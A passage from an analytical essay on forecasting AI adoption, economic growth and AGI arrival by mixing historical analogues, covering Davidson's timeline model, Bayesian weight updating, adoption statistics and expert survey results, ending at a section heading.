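Davidson at first thought updating the weights was optional, and perhaps a mistake. An argument about a red button changed this view. Under one hypothesis, each press of the button has a 50% chance of making a sound, and under the other, the button never does. Alex gives each hypothesis a weight of 50% and never changes the weights.

Alex must give at least a 50% chance to the button staying silent forever, since that is the weight on the second hypothesis. But Alex gives the first press a 25% chance of making a sound. With fixed weights, the second and third presses get 25% too, so the chance of three silent presses is 0.75³, or 42%. Three silent presses can't be less likely than permanent silence. Someone who knew of the inconsistency could offer Alex a set of bets that Alex would accept and that would be certain to lose Alex money.

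Fixed weights cause the same error in the AGI example. Seen from 1956, the three rules give an average chance of 56% that 64 years pass without AGI. A forecaster who averages the three hazards each year with fixed weights, then multiplies the yearly chances of no AGI, gets 42% here too. Updating the weights every year raises the result to 56%, because the optimistic rule counts for less as the years without AGI accumulate.

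This argument applies to mixtures. A forecaster who thinks the true hazard is an average of three components, all operating at once, can consistently keep the shares fixed and answer 42%. It is inconsistent to call the weights probabilities and then treat them as shares.

### Objections to the trial model

Critics dispute the assumption that each year is a trial with the same underlying chance of success. An invention has prerequisites, and until they exist the chance of success is close to zero. Inventors in ancient Greece couldn't have made an electric light bulb however many of them tried, so their failures would have been no evidence about the prospects in 1870. Defenders reply that invention often proceeds by trial and error, as when Edison's laboratory tried thousands of materials for the bulb's filament. But Edison's search was a short final stage of a much longer history, and an AGI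 forecast has to model all of that history.

Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that the inputs matter more than the form of the model. One alternative version requires several independent breakthroughs, so the chance of AGI starts near zero and rises over the first decades. Davidson chose the inputs so that each version gave the same chance of AGI within 100 years of 1956. When the first-year chance in the original model was 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% with one breakthrough, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

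That is a good answer for someone who knows only that AGI has not arrived, but a much weaker one for someone who also knows how much work is left. In another of Davidson's calculations, which starts from Laplace's 50%, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one breakthrough is still missing after 64 years of trying, and 0.8% if three independent breakthroughs are missing. So information that the model leaves out can change the forecast 25-fold, far more than updating the weights did.

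The model also leaves out how well AI systems perform, which Davidson describes as a limitation. This omission matters more now than it did in 2021. AGI in Davidson's sense had not arrived by the end of 2025 either, so a forecaster could update the three rules on five more failures. Their weights would still be about 7%, 36% and 57%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 5.4% to 3.7%, mostly because fewer years would be left. Anyone who had watched language models improve over those five years would probably have raised their estimate instead. Bayes' rule can't use that improvement, because none of the three rules assigns it a probability. To learn from AI's performance, a forecaster has to write down in advance what performance each analogue predicts.

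An academic reviewer objected to Davidson's last step, which averages the rules' probabilities into one. The average doesn't show whether the forecaster has good evidence for 8% or is unsure whether to trust a rule that gives 1% or one that gives 20%, and a cautious decision-maker might treat those cases differently. Davidson replied that a single probability is enough for anyone who maximises expected value, but agreed that people who make decisions in other ways would need the separate rules. Publishing the rules and their weights alongside the average would serve both groups.

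### Correlated evidence

Updating can go wrong even when the formula is right. The most common mistake is probably to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose ten surveys in year 5 all find 4% adoption. Treating them as independent multiplies the likelihood ratio of 1.91 by itself ten times, giving 636 to one, and the fast analogue's weight jumps to 99.8%. But most of the assumed error came from AI's own departure from its analogue, and all ten surveys measure the same departure. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, n surveys with the same result are worth only

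n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten surveys are worth about 1.2, and the weight rises to 69%, only three points more than after one survey.

Surveys in successive years aren't independent evidence, since most people who used AI in year 5 will still use it in year 6. The forecaster can correct for this by asking how probable the new figure was given the earlier ones. Davidson's survival formula does this automatically, because each factor is the chance of another failure after all the previous failures. With adoption data, the forecaster can estimate the correlation between years or, more simply, treat the whole curve so far as one observation. Software sales, chip orders and adoption surveys may all reflect one investment boom, so they shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

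### Weights chosen after seeing the data

Davidson warns that the initial weights must not reflect the failure to build AGI, since the update already accounts for it. A forecaster who knows the history can easily break this rule. Suppose someone in 2020 finds weights of 7%, 36% and 56% reasonable, partly because AI has disappointed for so long, and then updates them on the same 64 years without AGI. The weights become 1%, 29% and 70%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 5.4% to 3.9%.

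One remedy is to imagine, as Davidson does, having been isolated since 1956, which directs attention to what people could have known at the start. But nobody can fully forget the outcome, and Davidson also chose the range of first-year chances knowing about the 64 years of failure. It is safer to choose current weights directly, using everything known so far, and apply Bayes' rule only to later evidence. The forecaster should publish those weights with a date and the size of error they will use, since, as in the year-5 example, a convenient choice of error can produce almost any result.

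The same caution applies to the list of analogues. If a forecaster adds smartphones because AI, like smartphones, started fast, they have already used the early data and shouldn't use it again to raise the smartphones' weight.

### Near-certainty in a bad analogue

Bayes' rule compares the analogues only with each other, so the weight on one can approach 100% even if it fits badly. In year 15, the fast curve predicts 88% adoption and the slow one 2%. Suppose a survey finds 40%, and the forecaster has assumed a small error of 0.5 in log-odds. The survey figure is then 4.8 standard deviations from the fast curve and 6.7 from the slow one. Both fit badly, but the likelihood ratio favours the fast curve by about 49,000 to one. The forecaster would become almost certain of the fast curve, even though the chance of a miss this large under it was less than one in 500,000.

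A catch-all prevents this if it assigns a probability to the data as well as to the final outcome. Suppose the weights before the survey were 50% on the fast analogue, 40% on the slow one and 10% on a catch-all that made every level of adoption in year 15 equally likely. After the survey, the catch-all has more than 99.9% of the weight. This correctly shows that neither analogue fits the survey, but it isn't yet a useful forecast. The forecaster now needs new analogues or a wider margin of error.

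Before looking at the new weights, the forecaster should also check how far off the best analogue's prediction was. If AI outcomes keep falling between the analogues' predictions, the forecaster should add combinations of the analogues to the mixture, as Minka recommended.

### Data that can't tell the analogues apart

When the evidence fits every analogue about equally well, the weights barely change. Davidson's rules with first-year chances of 1/1000 and 1/10,000 both made 64 years without AGI very likely. Equal weights on the two therefore become 49% and 51%, although the first gives a chance of AGI by 2036 about nine times as high as the second. The choice between them still depends almost entirely on the forecaster's initial judgement.

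Adoption data can be equally unhelpful. The earlier surveys in years 6, 8 and 10, for example, matched both a blend of two kinds of sector and a single S-curve. If a forecaster treats these two accounts as rivals in a mixture, gives them even odds and assumes an error of 5 percentage points, the three surveys shift the probability of each from 50% by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A single survey in year 15 that matched one account would favour it over the other by more than 1,000 to one.

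Before collecting evidence, a forecaster can work out what each analogue predicts and look for quantities on which they disagree. In this example, the blend implies that by year 10 half of the workers in fast sectors and about 1% of those in slow sectors will be using AI, while the single curve implies about 21% in both. A survey in year 10 that recorded workers' industries could distinguish between the two forecasts without waiting until year 15.

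## Forecasting how fast AI spreads and how much growth it brings

AI's spread is easier to forecast by analogy than most of its effects, because earlier technologies left adoption records and AI now has several years of its own. Electricity spread more slowly than the other usual analogues. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station, the first commercial central power station in the United States, opened in New York in September 1882 and had just over 500 customers by 1884, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Shmoop's study guide *The 1920s Statistics* puts the share of homes with electricity at 35% in 1920 and 68% in 1929. By 1940, 78.7% of occupied American homes had electric lights, according to *History and the Census*.

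In the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming date each later technology from its first mass-market version: the personal computer from the IBM PC, the internet from its opening to commercial traffic, and generative AI from ChatGPT.

| Technology | Start | Early adoption | Time to about 40% | Later adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
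| Electricity | September 1882 | About 500 customers after 2 years | About 40 years | 79% after 58 years |
| Personal computer | August 1981 | 20% after 3 years | About 12 years | 66% after 20 years |
| Internet | April 1995 | 20% after 2 years | About 5 years | 75% after 20 years |
| Generative AI | November 2022 | 45% after just under 2 years | Under 2 years | 61% after just under 4 years |

The comparison with electricity is rough because its figures are for homes and the others are for people. The AI figures come from a survey that the three economists have repeated since August 2024. In their current data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, use among Americans aged 18 to 64 rises from 44.6% in August 2024 to 61.8% in May 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* gives 60.8% for August 2026. The economists originally published 39.4% for August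 2024, which is 5.2 percentage points below the current figure. That gap is more than half as large as the rise over the following year, so a forecaster who fits weights to early data should expect the data to change.

AI has also spread faster than the trend across technologies would suggest. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that the time a new technology took to reach 70% of American homes fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 years in 2000. Extending the trend to 2022 gives about 8 years to reach 10% adoption and 10.5 years to reach 30%. ChatGPT alone had 10% of Americans as weekly users in just under two years, and 30% about six months later. A forecast that allowed for the acceleration would still have overestimated both times by a factor of about four. The trend leaves out technologies that never reached 70%, so it probably overstates how fast technologies usually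 spread.

### Access, use at work and productivity

AI adoption can mean that people have tried AI, that they use it in their jobs, or that it has raised output per hour. AI may follow a different analogue on each measure. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports a survey by a technology trade association on how many people have tried AI. For use at work, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study by Gallup and two non-profit groups, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys of firms and workers.

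| Measure (United States) | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who have ever used generative AI | 75% | November 2026 | Wham |
| Adults who use it every day | 30% | November 2026 | Wham |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 40.5% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly | 28% | October 2026 | Chalfant |
| Firms that have adopted AI | 18% | End of 2025 | Allen |
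| Work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Work hours saved by using it | 2.1% | August 2026 | Harvard University |

Access to AI is already above the range of the analogues. Three and a half years after their starting dates, about 21% of people used personal computers and 30% used the internet, if adoption rose steadily between the figures in the first table. The comparable figure for AI is 62%, so no blend of the two can match it. A mixture that starts with equal weights would move toward the internet, by an amount that depends on the assumed error. The internet's weight rises to 58% with the error of 1.5 in log-odds from the year-5 example, and to 95% with an error of 0.5. With the smaller error, however, AI is 2.7 standard deviations above the internet's curve, which is a reason to add a faster analogue or give more weight to the catch-all.

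One plausible reason for the gap is that people could try ChatGPT for free, on devices and connections they already had, whereas electricity companies had to wire each house and early computers were expensive. Because AI's fast start depended partly on computers and the internet having already spread, those two technologies are poor guides to how quickly people gain access to AI. They may still be good guides to how long firms take to reorganise around a new tool.

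AI's spread at work looks more like the computer's, but faster. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* compares the 28% of workers using AI two years after ChatGPT's release with the 25% using computers three years after the IBM PC's, and calls the rates similar. Harvard University's tracker now shows AI reaching about 44% in a third of the time computers took. The series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* rises from 33.3% in August 2024 to 45.2% in May 2026.

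The August 2026 figure of 40.5% was almost five points lower than May's. If both surveys had about as many employed respondents as the 2024 survey (roughly 3,200), the drop is almost four times the standard error of the difference. Survey weighting would make the true error larger, and one survey isn't enough to establish a decline. If the decline continued, a blend of past successes would miss it, but a mixture could allow for it in its catch-all.

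The national figure for AI use at work is a total over occupations, so it blends very different adoption rates. According to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), 87.3% of computer and information research scientists use AI at work, compared with 5.3% of animal caretakers. Adoption exceeds one half in only 40% of occupations and under 3% of individual tasks. Most occupations therefore contain both users and non-users, so a forecaster can't simply put computing on a fast curve and manual work on a slow one. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that people will use it more widely in their jobs as they gain experience.

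Measured productivity has changed least. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of their firms actively used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States, but it doesn't claim that AI caused it. If workers turned the 2.1% of time they save into extra output, output per hour would rise by about 2% in total.

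### When a productivity surge might come

Electricity and computers took a long time to raise national productivity. The economic historian Paul David pointed out that American factories made their largest gains from electric power in the 1920s, about 40 years after the Pearl Street power station opened. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that information technology arguably added 0.65 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the late 1990s, roughly 15 years after the IBM PC went on sale.

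If the lag between ChatGPT's release and a productivity surge from AI is as long as the computer's lag, the surge would come in about 2037. With electricity's longer lag, it would come in about 2062. Blending the two dates with equal weights gives a single forecast of about 2050, while mixing them with equal weights keeps both dates and gives each a 50% chance.

Suppose offices follow the computer's timetable, while factories and hospitals follow electricity's. The forecaster should then blend the sectors' growth rates instead of the dates. With equal shares, the forecast is two surges of about half the size, around 2037 and 2062, and no surge around 2050. If one obstacle holds back every sector, such as managers' slowness to redesign work, there will be a single surge at an uncertain date, and the forecaster needs a mixture of the two timetables. If the early 2040s then pass without a surge,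 most of the mixture's weight will move to electricity's timetable, and the expected date will move toward 2062.

AI's faster adoption complicates both forecasts. If the wait for productivity gains shrank as much as the time to reach 44% of workers, the computer's 15-year lag would become 5 years, and the surge would come in about 2027. Shortening the lag this way is reasonable if it came from waiting for firms to buy computers, but not if it came from reorganising work, which may take as long now as it did then.

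### AI as a normal technology or a break with precedent

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations, laws and working habits change slowly even when AI methods improve quickly. They argue that inventing methods, developing useful products and adopting those products are separate stages, each with its own limits on speed. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around it.

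Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that headline adoption figures exaggerate how much people use AI. The St. Louis Fed estimated that the original 39.4% adoption rate for August 2024 corresponded to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The latest figure for work hours, 5.3%, is above that range, so use has deepened, but people still don't use AI in almost 95% of work hours.

This position puts nearly all the weight on one family of analogues. The opposing view is that no past technology could substitute for human labour in general, so none is a good guide to one that can. Karger and colleagues summarise the theory that if AI can automate both production and research, growth will keep accelerating, because extra output pays for more AI, which produces more output and more ideas. They cite a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers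 build AI that can broadly replace human labour, and a 2021 report by Davidson that discusses growth of around 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate.

Critics reply that the work AI can't do will limit overall growth. If AI made software almost free but left nursing unchanged, most spending would shift to nursing and similar work, and total growth would slow to the pace at which that work improves. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Regulation, limited energy supplies and the time that physical experiments take could also keep growth from accelerating.

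Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. The two camps agreed that AI would be a normal technology until far more capable systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon. They still disagree, largely about how probable that is, and therefore about the weights in a mixture.

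Under a mixture, someone who believes AI is a normal technology would have to give a probability that it isn't, and let that probability affect the forecast. They could no longer leave out explosive growth just because they consider it unlikely. They would also have to say in advance what evidence would raise the probability. Slow diffusion through firms is a reason to give a low probability, but it is a weaker reason if AI systems could run firms or research projects themselves.

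Someone who expects a break would have to accept that their most likely forecast is ordinary growth, unless they give the break more than half the weight. They would also have to let quiet productivity figures count against them. Suppose they start with 20% on a break, and the chance of seeing no clear productivity effect by 2026 was 90% if AI is normal and 60% if a break is coming (illustrative numbers). The weight on a break falls to 14%:

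0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.143

They could reply that the theory predicts explosive growth only after AI can replace most workers, so unremarkable figures before then were almost as likely either way. If the 60% becomes 85%, the weight falls only to 19%. That is a fair defence, but it means the popularity of chatbots isn't good evidence for a break either, because both sides could have expected people to try a free and useful product quickly. Growth in the years after AI can do most jobs would be much better evidence.

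### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues provide the most detailed forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. To correct for this, they reweighted the economists by experience and continent, which had little effect on the main results.

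Participants gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
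- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and cuts years of research to months or days.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely people use it. On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters gave 45.0% to slow progress and 12.6% to rapid, while the public gave 40.8% to slow and 18.1% to rapid.

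Each group also forecast growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, both overall and assuming each scenario. The medians for average yearly growth were:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
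| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists thought AI would probably advance a great deal by 2030 but expected growth to stay almost where it is. Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks, their median forecast was that growth in the late 2040s would be below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. To explain their answers, they most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, with electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

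The economists' forecasts of AI use can already be given an early check. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist 10.1% of American work hours in 2030, or 24.2% in the rapid scenario, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. The August 2026 figure was 5.3%. If the share keeps rising by about one percentage point a year, it will be a little over 9% by late 2030, close to the 10.1% forecast. But adoption may follow an S-curve, which would make a straight line a crude forecast, and the rapid scenario could still begin late in the decade.

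The overall growth forecast is consistent with the scenarios. For 2025–2029, the economists' medians were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. Weighting these by the scenario probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%

which matches their overall median. But the 2.5% doesn't show how uncertain they were about the rapid scenario. For labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, the economists' median for 2050 was 58.3% overall and 55.0% with rapid progress. Their combined distribution for the rapid scenario also gave about a one-in-seven chance of a rate below 45%, which would mean tens of millions fewer people in the labour force.

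### Two ways to combine the answers

Participants gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth, and Karger and colleagues combined them in two ways. For their main results, they took the median answer at each percentile. This is close to quantile averaging, except that a few extreme answers have little effect on a median. To study disagreement, they fitted a distribution to each person's answers and averaged the probabilities. For economists, the results were:

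| GDP growth forecast | Median answers | Pooled distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall, 10th percentile | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 2025–2029, overall, 90th percentile | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| 2025–2029, rapid, 90th percentile | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| 2045–2049, rapid, 90th percentile | 7.0% | 8.4% |

The main results imply a 10% chance that growth in the rapid case will exceed 7.0% by the late 2040s. In the pooled distribution, that threshold is 8.4%. The researchers prefer the medians for accuracy, citing work by Lichtendahl and colleagues on averaging quantiles. They also cap growth at 10% when they calculate the pooled spread, although some AI experts forecast higher growth.

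The pooled distribution mixes forecasters' answers, and its weights set how much each answer counts. They don't measure how likely electrification or any other analogue is to be the right guide to AI. If most economists reason from electrification, cars and computers, the pooled forecast mostly reflects those three analogues. A forecaster who wants the mixture to include explosive growth has to give it a weight directly, because adding more economists who hold the same opinion won't include it.

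### What the forecasters disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the pooled forecasts into four parts. For the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2025–2029, the shares were:

| Source of variance | Share |
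|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between people about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economic effects of a given level of AI was therefore about 50 times as large as disagreement about the level itself. The pattern was similar for 2045–2049 and for other outcomes, such as unemployment and wealth inequality. In February 2026, experts on Murphy and colleagues' panel thought the rapid scenario more likely than these participants had, but made much the same economic forecasts.

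The scenarios combine software and robotics, so two people considering the same scenario may have pictured different machines. Some of what the researchers count as economic disagreement could therefore be disagreement about capabilities, though participants' written explanations suggest that this is a small part. The researchers also suspect that some participants kept their forecasts too close to the historical growth figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

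The result also depends on the economists' belief that capabilities matter little for growth. If p is the probability of the rapid scenario and d is the gap between mean growth in that scenario and in the others, the variance between scenarios is

p(1 − p)d²

With p at 14%, the study's figures imply that d is only about one percentage point. When d is that small, even strong disagreement about p can't add much variance. If d were 18 points, as it might be for someone who expects explosive growth, the variance between scenarios would be more than 300 times as large. Cunningham could therefore be right about the dispute between economists and technologists, even though most economists disagree with each other about something else.

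The finding suggests that the weights in a mixture of analogues should reflect how likely the economy is to respond to capable AI in the way each analogue implies. A forecaster who becomes more confident that AI will surpass people at most tasks still has to decide whether growth will then follow the path of electrification or be much faster.

### Why averaging growth rates hides the tail

Growth compounds, so a small probability of very fast growth has a large effect on expected output. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy has a 90% chance of growing at a constant 2% a year over 25 years and a 10% chance of growing at a constant 20%. With continuous compounding, output after t years at rate r is e^(rt) times its starting level.

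A forecaster who blends the rates gets 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, and output multiplies by e^0.95, or 2.6. In the mixture, output multiplies by e^0.5 = 1.6 with 90% probability and by e^5 = 148 with 10% probability. The median is 1.6 and the mean is

0.9 × 1.65 + 0.1 × 148.4 = 16.3

The blend is therefore above the mixture's median and far below its mean. The gap between the blend and the mean grows with the length of the forecast:

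| Years | Blended rate | Mixture, median | Mixture, mean | Constant rate that gives the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 6.1% |
| 25 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times | 16 times | 11.2% |
| 50 | 6.7 times | 2.7 times | 2,205 times | 15.4% |

The argument comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's work on discount rates, which convert future benefits into present values. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), Weitzman showed that when the right rate is uncertain, one should average the discount factors, e^(−rt), instead of the rates. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A benefit of $100 in a century is worth $36.79 today at 1% and $0.67 at 5%, so its expected present value is $18.73, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.7%. Using the average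 rate of 3% would give only $4.98. As the horizon lengthens, the lowest rate increasingly determines the expected present value. With growth, the exponent is positive, so the highest rate dominates instead.

If the growth rate were drawn independently each year, with a 90% chance of 2% and a 10% chance of 20%, fast and slow years would largely average out. The mean after 25 years would be 2.7 times the starting level, almost the same as the blend. The mean is 16 times the starting level only if the economy stays on one path throughout. Even if AI could start 20% growth, an economy might not sustain it for 25 years. A forecaster who expects growth to run into limits should use a curve that flattens for the fast path.

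With the economists' numbers, blending and mixing give almost the same result. If there is a 14% chance that growth is 3.5% a year and it is otherwise 2.4%, blending the rates puts output after 25 years at 1.89 times its starting level, while the mixture's mean is 1.90. But if the alternative to 2% growth is 20%, a 1.1% chance of the faster rate is enough to double the mixture's mean. A forecaster who is almost 99% sure that AI is a normal technology would then expect twice as much output as one who is certain.

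The right multiple depends on the decision. An extra dollar usually matters less to people who are already rich, so a government might value each doubling of income equally. It would then average the logarithm of output, which is rt for a constant growth rate. In the example that average is 0.95, the same as with the blended rate, so that government should use 2.6. A pension fund that needs to know the most likely size of the economy should use 1.6. An investor who would own a fixed share of output and cares only about the average return should use 16, the multiple for expected output.

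## Forecasting when advanced AI arrives

AGI will arrive once or not at all, unlike adoption, which is a total over many workers. Forecasters can combine several analogues to estimate the arrival date by averaging their hazard rates, their dates or their probabilities, and the results can differ by decades.

As an illustration, suppose two analogues have equal weights. One is a research goal that was nearly within reach, with a constant hazard of 10% a year. The other needed a discovery that nobody could schedule, with a constant hazard of 1% a year. With a constant hazard h, the chance that the event has not happened after t years is e^(−ht) and the median wait is 0.693 / h, so the medians are 6.9 years and 69 years.

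Averaging the hazards gives 5.5% a year and a median of 0.693 / 0.055 = 12.6 years. In the mixture, the chance of arrival by year t is

1 − (e^(−0.1t) + e^(−0.01t)) / 2

which reaches 50% after 18 years. Averaging the two medians gives 38 years.

| | Average of the hazards | Mixture | Average of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 12.6 years | 18 years | 38 years |
| Mean wait | 18 years | 55 years | 55 years |
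| Arrival by year 10 | 42% | 36% | 17% |
| Arrival by year 50 | 94% | 69% | 60% |
| Arrival by year 100 | 99.6% | 82% | 84% |

The first and last columns are both blends. The last column averages the two distributions at every percentile, not only at the median. The two columns differ because a blend depends on the scale used, as it did with adoption curves.

Averaging the hazards is right if both processes operate at once and share the research effort. Suppose half of all effort goes into an approach that would have a 10% hazard if it received all the effort, and half into one that would have a 1% hazard. If each hazard is proportional to effort, the total hazard is 5.5%. If the analogues are instead rival accounts of how hard AGI is, the forecaster needs the mixture.

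### Why a mixture's hazard falls

The mixture's hazard also starts at 5.5%, but it falls with every year that passes without the event. It is the average of the analogues' hazards, weighted by how probable each analogue still is:

h(t) = Σ wᵢhᵢe^(−hᵢt) / Σ wᵢe^(−hᵢt)

Twenty years without AGI had a probability of 13.5% under the fast analogue and 81.9% under the slow one. The fast analogue's weight therefore falls from 50% to 13.5 / (13.5 + 81.9), or 14.2%, and the hazard in year 20 is

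0.142 × 10% + 0.858 × 1% = 2.3%

When the analogues are mixed, the annual probability of AGI, given that it hasn't yet arrived, falls from 3.6% in year 10 to 1.1% in year 50. It falls because the years without AGI show that the fast analogue was probably the wrong guide, not because AGI has become harder to build. Davidson updated in the same way on 64 years without AGI.

When each analogue's hazard is constant, the mixture's hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the analogues' hazards under the current weights. Here it initially falls by 0.2 percentage points a year. If growing investment raises the hazard under each analogue, the mixture's hazard can still rise, but more slowly than the analogues' hazards rise on average.

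An honest forecaster who mixes analogues can look evasive, because the remaining wait they forecast grows as years pass without AGI. The mixture's median wait is 18 years at the start, but after 20 years without AGI it is another 54 years. A forecaster who had averaged the hazards would still expect AGI in 12.6 years, however long they had already waited.

### Soon or much later

Those two analogues never produce two humps, because a constant hazard makes the earliest years the most likely ones under both. Two humps appear when the slow analogue makes an early arrival improbable. Suppose a forecaster gives 45% to AGI arriving around year 5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and 55% to around year 40, with a standard deviation of 10 years (illustrative again):

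| Years from now | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | 45% |
| 10–20 | 1% |
| 20–30 | 7% |
| 30–40 | 19% |
| 40–50 | 19% |
| After 50 | 9% |

AGI could be quite likely within ten years and very unlikely in the ten years after that, if current methods will either be enough fairly soon or fail for a reason that takes decades to fix. Investment is another reason the odds could fall after the first decade. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress, allows for growth in computing power to slow as developers run into limits on chips, money and energy. If the present rush of spending doesn't produce AGI, later progress may have to rely on slower growth in computing power.

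The median of this forecast is about year 27, but there is less than a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within five years of that date. The median is also unstable, as it was for the adoption curves. Shifting ten points of weight from the late hump to the early one moves the median from year 27 to year 7.

A forecast that mixes analogues is more useful if it gives the chance that AGI arrives within 10, 20 and 50 years, the chance that it never arrives, and the weight and median of each hump in the distribution. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which observations would require reconsidering the forecast, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Such observations could indicate which hump the arrival date will fall in before AGI arrives.

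Forecasting the midpoint between two possible trends can lead to large errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews forecasts made over the previous 18 months, including his own. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Todd also gave too little weight to further acceleration, so the midpoint wasn't the only cause of the error. One outcome can't show that the midpoint was a poor forecast when it was made, but a mixture of the two trends would at least have shown readers that the faster one could continue.

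### The expert panel's date

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI's arrival. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The system is compared with how people performed in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

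The panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and the median expert put it at 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80% and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

A headline that says "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't recognise AGI this century. Multiplying by 80% puts it back:

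| By year | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability must be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the headline date.

This date is approximate, partly because the calculation draws a straight line between two points. A curve that flattened over those years would cross 62.5% slightly earlier, perhaps in 2056. More importantly, the calculation multiplies medians that may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 20%, 90% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts'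 own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 19%, 72% and 15%, with a median of 19%. To calculate the date properly, a forecaster would need to multiply each expert's two answers before combining the results across experts.

The question's date also depends on when panellists recognise that a system meets the standard. They could argue for years about a system that already does, or the system could be too expensive to qualify at first. The date is therefore probably somewhat later than when a laboratory first builds something comparable.

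### How surveys turn answers into a date

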